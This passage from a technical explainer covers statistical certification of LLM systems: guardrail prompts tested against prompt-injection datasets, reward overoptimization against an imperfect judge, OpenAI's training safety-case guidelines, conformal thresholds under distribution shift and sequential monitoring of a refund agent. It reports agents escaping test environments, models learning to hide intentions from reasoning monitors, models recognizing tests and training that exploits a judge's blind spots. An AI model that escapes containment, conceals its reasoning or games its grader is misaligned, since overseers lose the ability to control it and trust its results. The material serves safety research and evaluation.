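This correction tightens the limit on missed attacks proportionally more when there is less data. The smaller of two datasets on prompt injection (hidden or direct instructions meant to hijack a model) has 149 labelled attacks. With α at 10 percent, a single fixed prompt could miss 9 of them and still pass, but a prompt chosen from 20 candidates could miss only 5. With the 903 attacks in the larger dataset, the limit falls from about 78 misses to about 67. CPS found no acceptable prompt in 4 of 12 combinations of model, dataset and tolerance,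 including both that used the smaller dataset and a 10 percent tolerance.

The second method, CRISP, writes new prompts in response to earlier test results. The candidates then depend on the test data, so dividing δ by their number is no longer valid. CRISP therefore limits the information that the search receives from the test. It first calculates a bound from the training data, and checks it against the protected data only if the bound is within the tolerance. If the protected data support the bound, the search receives only that confirmation. Otherwise, it receives a rounded estimate, which uses part of a fixed budget. The search stops when the budget runs out.

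CRISP found an acceptable prompt in all 12 combinations, but it wasn't always the better method. With GPT-4o mini, the larger dataset and a 10 percent tolerance, CRISP's prompt allowed only 58 percent of harmless messages, compared with 84 percent for the prompt from CPS. This is probably because a CRISP prompt also has to pass on the small training set, at a higher confidence level.

Every certified prompt stayed within its tolerance on the test data, while the original hand-written prompt missed 60 percent of attacks in the same setting. Jawad and colleagues also repeated the CRISP experiment on 50 random splits of the larger dataset at tolerances of 20 and 30 percent. CRISP returned a prompt in 99 of the 100 runs, and no prompt exceeded its tolerance. At the 20 percent tolerance, the prompts missed 9 percent of attacks on average, so the method is quite cautious.

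The guarantee covers one attempt per attack, with attacks drawn from the same distribution as the labelled examples. In a separate experiment, an attacker could try up to 100 variants of each attack. At most 7 percent of attacks succeeded against the prompt that CRISP had certified at 10 percent, compared with 80 percent against a prompt from an ordinary optimizer. But the experiment used only 30 attacks, so 7 percent is two attacks, and the true rate could be nearly 20 percent.

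Tolerances of 10 to 30 percent apply only to attacks, so the refund agent's overall failure rate can be much lower. If hostile users make up 1 percent of customers and ordinary customers cause no failures, a guardrail that misses 1 attack in 100 keeps the overall failure rate at or below 1 in 10,000. To certify a prompt chosen from 20 candidates at that miss rate with 95 percent confidence, the company would need to test it on about 600 labelled attacks with no misses. It would also need to know the share of hostile users and repeat the test when those users change their methods.

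### Optimization against the judge

These corrections account for chance in the choice of test cases, but not for a judge that makes the same mistake every time. Training against such a judge tends to produce outputs that it wrongly accepts.

Suppose that the refund agent fails in 10 of every 10,000 conversations before training. In 9 of them it pays a refund too early, which the judge always recognizes. In the tenth it grants a goodwill credit too early, which the judge always misses. Training penalizes the failures that the judge flags and eliminates 99 percent of them:

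| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that the judge recognizes | 9 in 10,000 | 0.09 in 10,000 |
| Failures that the judge misses | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| True failure rate | 10 in 10,000 | 1.09 in 10,000 |
| The judge's sensitivity | 90% | 8% |
| Estimate that assumes 90 percent sensitivity | 10 in 10,000 | 0.1 in 10,000 |

The agent has improved, but its failure rate is still slightly above the tolerance, while the company believes the rate is a tenth of the tolerance. If credits please customers and draw no penalty, training may also make them more common. More test conversations wouldn't reveal the problem, because the judge would miss the credits in those too.

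Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used one large reward model in place of human raters and trained smaller reward models on its labels. As they optimized a language model against one of the smaller reward models, the score from that reward model kept rising, but the score from the large one rose and then fell. Choosing the highest-scoring of many replies had a similar effect, so a judge can lose accuracy even if the company only uses it to select outputs.

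One remedy is to keep a second judge out of training and use it only for the final test. This helps if the two judges make different mistakes, but the second judge gradually loses its independence if the company keeps retraining the agent until it passes. It is more reliable to have people audit randomly chosen conversations with the finished agent. The company also has to remeasure the judge's sensitivity after each round of training, using planted failures that include new methods such as the goodwill credit. For the refund rule, checking the tool log for every way of moving money avoids most of the problem.

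### Safety cases before further training

Developers of the most capable models must make safety decisions during training. In September 2026, after incidents in which its agents escaped their test environments, OpenAI published guidelines titled *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. They call for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI describes safety cases as something to work towards, and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power will be difficult.

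According to 卜's article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, the documentation should cover the training itself, the isolated environments in which models run, and live monitoring. Someone from another team looks for weaknesses in the argument and writes a dissenting report, which the training team has to answer. Senior leaders then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. If nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.

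Some of the guidelines address optimization against the judge. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that, under the guidelines, automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning. If graders penalized bad intentions in the reasoning, training could teach the model to hide them, and a monitor that reads the reasoning would miss more failures. The article adds that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models.

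Neither the Indian Express article nor *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, mentions a maximum probability of harm or a confidence level. The Indian Express mentions "blocking thresholds" for models that recognize tests, and thezvi lists an item on residual risk, but neither gives numbers. Anthropic wrote in an earlier set of safety-case sketches that a safety case should ideally support a bound on the probability of catastrophe, although it thought a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety was probably infeasible.

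A probability bound for a whole training run would be hard to justify, because a test of today's checkpoint doesn't cover the model that training will produce next week. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company relies more on isolation and monitoring during training, when it is less certain how the model will behave. OpenAI could more easily state a probabilistic specification for these safeguards. The guidelines include monitoring with high recall (sensitivity). A more definite version might require 95 percent confidence that the monitor misses at most 1 in 100 escape attempts. OpenAI could show this by staging 299 independent attempts if the monitor caught them all, but the result would apply only to attempts like the staged ones.

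Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that OpenAI resumed this type of training on October 1, three days after it published the guidelines. OpenAI said in November that it had introduced safety cases. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes a later proposal by two OpenAI leaders that would require companies to show that their safeguards are adequate before their models exceed set levels of capability. Those levels would limit a model's capabilities rather than its failure rate.

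Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, objects that nobody knows how to make a convincing safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. He expects companies under commercial pressure to continue dangerous work with a stamp of approval. A tested limit on missed escape attempts wouldn't answer this objection, since a dangerous model might try something the testers hadn't thought of. But the limit would give whoever writes the dissenting report a definite claim to check.

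## Keeping the guarantee valid after release

A certificate for the refund agent covers one version of the agent and one distribution of conversations. After release, either can change:

| Event | What the company sees | What it must test again |
|---|---|---|
| New users | More conversations of some kinds, such as a new language or larger orders | Groups that are new or had few test cases |
| Changed prompt or tool | An entry in its own change log | The whole agent, and whether the log still records every way to pay |
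| Model update | A new version number, or different replies to a fixed set of prompts | The whole agent, the thresholds of any filter, and the judge's error rates |
| Hostile adaptation | Similar stories from many accounts, more failed identity checks, or nothing unusual | The failure rate for hostile users, with the new method of attack |

New users change only the input distribution, so earlier results for each group remain usable. A new prompt, tool or model changes the per-input failure probability p(x), so the old results describe a different agent. Bensalem and colleagues note that a contract keeps its structure after a model update, but its probabilities have to come from new runs.

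Testing only the difference between two versions saves few runs. To show that an edited prompt changes the outcome of fewer than 1 in 10,000 conversations, the company needs about 30,000 paired runs with no difference in outcome, as many as a full zero-failure test needs. But if ordinary code blocks every refund until the identity check succeeds, that guarantee still holds after a model update, as long as nobody changes the code or adds another way to issue refunds.

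### Reweighting the calibration cases

In the earlier example of sorting messages into departments, the error rate was 55 percent for Spanish messages and 5 percent for English ones. If Spanish messages rise from 10 to 50 percent of the traffic, the overall error rate rises from 10 to 30 percent.

Weighted conformal prediction, which Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues introduced in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019), corrects the threshold without new labels. Let w(x) = Q(x)/P(x) be how many times as likely input x is in the new traffic Q as in the old traffic P. For a new input x, calibration case i gets the weight

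$$\pi_i=\frac{w(x_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}w(x_j)+w(x)} .$$

The threshold is the smallest score at which the weights of the calibration cases at or below it add up to at least 1 − ε. The new case also has a weight, and its score is treated as infinite. With equal weights, this is the ordinary conformal threshold.

In the example, Spanish messages are 5 times as likely as before and English messages 0.56 times as likely, so each Spanish calibration case gets nine times the weight of an English one. The company can estimate such ratios by training a classifier to distinguish old messages from an equal number of new ones. If the classifier gives a message probability g of being new, the message's estimated ratio is g/(1 − g).

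The method assumes that only the mix of inputs has changed. For any given input, the correct answer and the system's behaviour must have the same probabilities as before, so the method does not apply after a model update. The old data must also contain every kind of input in the new traffic.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, using 5,000 random splits and a coverage target of 90 percent. Ordinary conformal intervals contained the true value 90.2 percent of the time without a shift and 82.2 percent with one. Weighting raised the shifted figure to 90.8 percent, but the results varied more between splits. The weights were exact because the researchers had created the shift themselves.

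The extra variation arises because a few cases carry much of the weight. A common measure of this loss is the effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w(x_i)\right)^2}{\sum_i w(x_i)^2}.$$

With 100 Spanish and 900 English calibration messages, the effective sample size is 360 instead of 1,000. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) notes that capping large weights makes the estimate vary less but generally biases it.

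For rare failures, the effective sample size can be large even when the evidence is weak. Suppose that 300 of the refund agent's 30,000 test conversations involve hostile users, and their share of traffic rises from 1 to 5 percent. The effective sample size is still about 25,800. But even if none of those 300 conversations failed, they only show that hostile users succeed less than about 1 percent of the time. At 5 percent of traffic, hostile users could therefore cause up to about 5 failures per 10,000 conversations.

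Some confidence bounds depend on the largest weight instead. In an example from *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026), one small group becomes about 21 times as likely. These bounds then treat the calibration set as 21 times smaller.

### Thresholds on new questions

Shen measured what happens without any correction. For five models, he chose a confidence threshold that kept the error rate within 20 percent on ARC, a set of school science questions, and then used it on TruthfulQA:

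| Model | Questions answered | Error rate above the 20 percent limit |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.8% | 1.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.8% | 10.8 points |
| Gemma3-12B | 99.4% | 12.6 points |
| Llama3.1-8B | 95.9% | 29.6 points |
| Gemma3-4B | 14.4% | 30.6 points |

Llama3.1-8B therefore got about half of its released answers wrong. Rescaling its confidence with data from TruthfulQA didn't help, because a correct answer had only a 52 percent chance of getting higher confidence than a wrong one. For Gemma3-12B, rescaling cut the excess to 0.9 points, but the model then answered only 35 percent of the questions. Only the two Qwen models had a certified threshold on the science questions, so for the other three the test shows only that an uncertified threshold failed to transfer. Kotte's transfers between datasets, described earlier, mostly failed too.

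A separate threshold for each group protects against a change in the mix of groups. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), a single threshold exceeded its limit in 31 to 39 percent of trials after a shift towards harder questions, while group thresholds stayed at or near the limit. But group thresholds can also reduce the share of questions answered, which fell from 85 to 48 percent in another of the paper's comparisons when each combination of subject and difficulty had its own threshold.

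*Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) combines weighting with a minimum share of questions that the system must answer, so that it can't pass by refusing nearly everything. The procedure uses labelled questions from the old distribution to bound the error rate and unlabelled questions from the new one to bound the share answered. If no threshold meets both limits with enough confidence, the procedure issues no certificate.

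The procedure was calibrated on SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages. The goal was to answer at least 60 percent of questions about news articles from NewsQA, with at most 10 percent of the answers wrong. The procedure certified neither Llama-3-8B nor DeepSeek-V4-Flash in any of the 2,000 trials. A later check with the correct answers suggested that the models could have answered only about 5 and 21 percent of the questions, respectively, within the error limit. Withholding certification was probably right, but a program that never certifies any model would have given the same results. A simpler method without the guarantee approved Llama-3-8B in 99.9 percent of trials, with an error rate of 27.8 percent.

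In simulations across 1,024 settings, the procedure certified 583 with known weights and 8 with estimated weights, with no violations in either case. In one setting, the version with estimated weights needed 64 times as much data to certify every time, though the two versions also differed in other ways. In one group of simulations, the amount of data needed had almost no correlation with the effective sample size (0.03) but correlated strongly with a similar measure calculated only over the answers the system would release (0.94).

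### Moving the threshold after each error

Adaptive conformal inference needs no weights, but it needs a label after each case. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace the fixed tolerance in the threshold calculation with a working level aₜ:

$$a_{t+1}=a_t+\gamma(\varepsilon-\text{err}_t),$$

where errₜ is 1 after an error and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. An error lowers the level and makes the next threshold stricter, while a success relaxes it slightly.

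The long-run guarantee follows from adding up these steps. After T cases,

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t-\varepsilon=\frac{a_1-a_{T+1}}{T\gamma}.$$

The level can't drift far. Below 0, the method keeps every possible label, so no error can occur and the level rises. Above 1, it keeps none, so an error is certain and the level falls. Since each step is smaller than γ, the level always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. The average error rate therefore differs from ε by at most

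$$\frac{\max(a_1,\,1-a_1)+\gamma}{T\gamma}.$$

This holds for any sequence of data, including one that an adversary chooses. With ε = a₁ = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the difference is at most 1.8 percentage points after 10,000 cases.

The same equation permits long runs of failures. If the first 900 cases are easy and produce no errors, the level rises from 0.1 to 0.55. The next 100 cases can all be errors, which brings the level back to 0.1. The average error rate over the 1,000 cases is still the guaranteed 10 percent.

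For rare failures, no step size works well. With γ = 0.005 and a tolerance of 1 in 10,000, a single wrongful refund pushes the level so far below zero that a filter would send the next 9,800 conversations to people. With γ = 0.00001, a month without failures raises the level enough to allow about 110 wrongful refunds in a row.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on stock-market volatility, where a fixed level failed badly for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis and the adaptive one didn't. The main results cover four stocks, chosen from twelve because the fixed level clearly failed on them. A later method, DtACI, runs several step sizes at once and gives more weight to those that have worked well. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) bounds DtACI's error rate over shorter periods.

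Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *PromptShift-CRC*, examined whether it helps to combine adaptation with weights. Their method predicts a ceiling for the risk score of each reply, giving more weight to past prompts that resemble the current one. If the current prompt is unlike the past ones, it relies more on the most recent cases. An error is a score above the ceiling. They tested it on five kinds of artificial data and on 4,000 prompts that GPT-2 continued, arranged in blocks by how toxic the prompts were. These are the error rates over the first 150 prompts after each change, with a target of 10 percent:

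| Method | Artificial data | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | 80.2% | 14.4% |
| Threshold from recent cases | 31.1% | 11.4% |
| Recent cases with adaptive level | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| PromptShift-CRC | 9.0% | 9.5% |

Almost all the improvement came from using recent cases and adapting the level. DtACI, which uses no similarity weights, reached 7.9 percent on the artificial data, partly by being more cautious than necessary. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, every method met the target, but the ceilings were so high that the system would have intervened on at least 99.9 percent of questions, even though the model answered 60.5 percent of them correctly.

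Opoku and Banahene also checked whether unfamiliar prompts predict errors. In the GPT-2 test, the 10% of prompts least similar to the earlier ones had an error rate 4.4 percentage points lower than the rest. A company that monitors only inputs could therefore raise false alarms and miss a real rise in failures.

### Monitoring by betting

A monitor that counts failures can use Wald's test in reverse, betting that the agent has become worse. To detect a rise from the tolerance ε to a higher rate p₁, the company starts with M = 1 and, after n conversations with x failures, has

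$$M=\left(\frac{p_1}{\varepsilon}\right)^{x}\left(\frac{1-p_1}{1-\varepsilon}\right)^{n-x}.$$

It raises an alarm when M reaches 1/δ, which is 20 for δ = 0.05. As with Wald's test, M has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 while the failure rate is at most ε. The conversations needn't be independent, as long as each one fails with probability at most ε whatever happened in the earlier ones.

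For ε = 1 in 10,000 and p₁ = 2 in 10,000, each failure doubles M and each success lowers it by about 0.01 percent. If the true rate has risen to 2 in 10,000, the average growth of ln M per conversation is

$$0.0002\times\ln 2-0.9998\times 0.0001\approx 0.0000386 .$$

M has to grow by ln 20 ≈ 3.0, so the alarm takes about

$$\frac{\ln 20}{0.0000386}\approx 78{,}000$$

labelled conversations. (The true average is nearer 84,000, because only a failure can push M past 20 and it usually overshoots.) With the log as judge, this is two or three days of traffic and about 16 wrongful refunds. If the rate rises to 10 in 10,000, the same bet takes only about 5,000 conversations.

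A long good period makes the monitor slower to detect a later problem. After a million conversations at half the permitted rate, M is so small that a rise to twice the permitted rate would take about 1.8 million more conversations to detect. The company can avoid this by resetting M to 1 every month, but this allows up to one false alarm every 20 months on average.

Labels from an imperfect judge are much less useful here. For the model judge with a false-positive rate of 0.5 percent, the same rise changes the flagged rate only from 0.509 to 0.518 percent. Detecting this takes about 3.8 million conversations, and a small change in the judge's own behaviour could cause a false alarm.

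Products such as M are examples of e-processes. Bensalem and colleagues see this kind of inference as a promising way to renew an agent's certificate as data arrive, but they consider its use in systems with several layers an open problem.

### Late and missing labels

The company can tell from the log at once whether an identity check came first, but it may take 60 days to learn that a customer who passed the check was an impostor. If the company counts failures when complaints arrive and successes only after 60 days, M rises too quickly. If it counts every conversation without a complaint as an immediate success, M rises too slowly. It can avoid both errors by waiting 60 days and then entering all the results in the order of the conversations. But if 2 in 10,000 conversations end in a refund to an impostor, the company would pay about 400 such refunds during the wait.

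A filter creates another gap, because the company often learns only whether the released replies were right. It can then monitor the error rate among those replies, but it can't tell whether the filter has become too strict, because it doesn't know how many withheld replies were acceptable. To estimate this, the company can have the people who take over after a reply is withheld grade the agent's unsent draft in a random tenth of cases. If the company has labels for all the released replies, each graded draft should count ten times in any estimate covering all traffic.

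Complaints are a poor substitute for random audits because people who get refunds by fraud don't report them. The audit sample must be unpredictable, and if a conversation's chance of selection depends on how suspicious it looks, the company must correct for this with weights. If people audit 1,000 random conversations a day, a doubling of the failure rate takes about 78 days to detect.

The company needs far fewer audits if it checks only conversations with a completed refund, because the bad event can't occur in any others. If one conversation in ten has a refund, the tolerance of 1 in 10,000 becomes 10 in 10,000 among those. Detecting a doubling then takes about 7,700 audits, or eight days. It also has to track the share of conversations with refunds, because the converted tolerance depends on that share.

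### When to narrow, recalibrate or withdraw

An alarm shows that the failure rate is too high but not why, so the company should first read the failures, of which there may be only about 16. If they share a feature that software can detect before the refund goes out, such as a forwarded e-mail, the company should narrow the agent's permitted uses and pass those conversations to people. It then has to test the narrowed agent on new conversations. It can't certify the agent with the old data, because removing the group in which the failures occurred will make that data look clean even if the narrowed agent's failure rate is still too high.

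Recalibration is the right response if the agent hasn't changed and a new random sample suggests that each group fails about as often as before, so that only the mix of groups has changed. The company can use weights until it has enough new labels to set the threshold directly, as long as every group that matters has enough cases of its own.

The company should withdraw the agent's permission to pay refunds if the failures share no detectable feature, someone changed the model or a tool without a new test, losses from stolen accounts exceed their separate budget, or the company no longer has labels it can trust. The agent can still answer questions while people approve the payments. Before the agent pays refunds again, the new version should pass the full test, including the latest attacks. It can then start with 1 percent of conversations, where even a failure rate of 10 in 10,000 would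 cause only about ten wrongful refunds a month.
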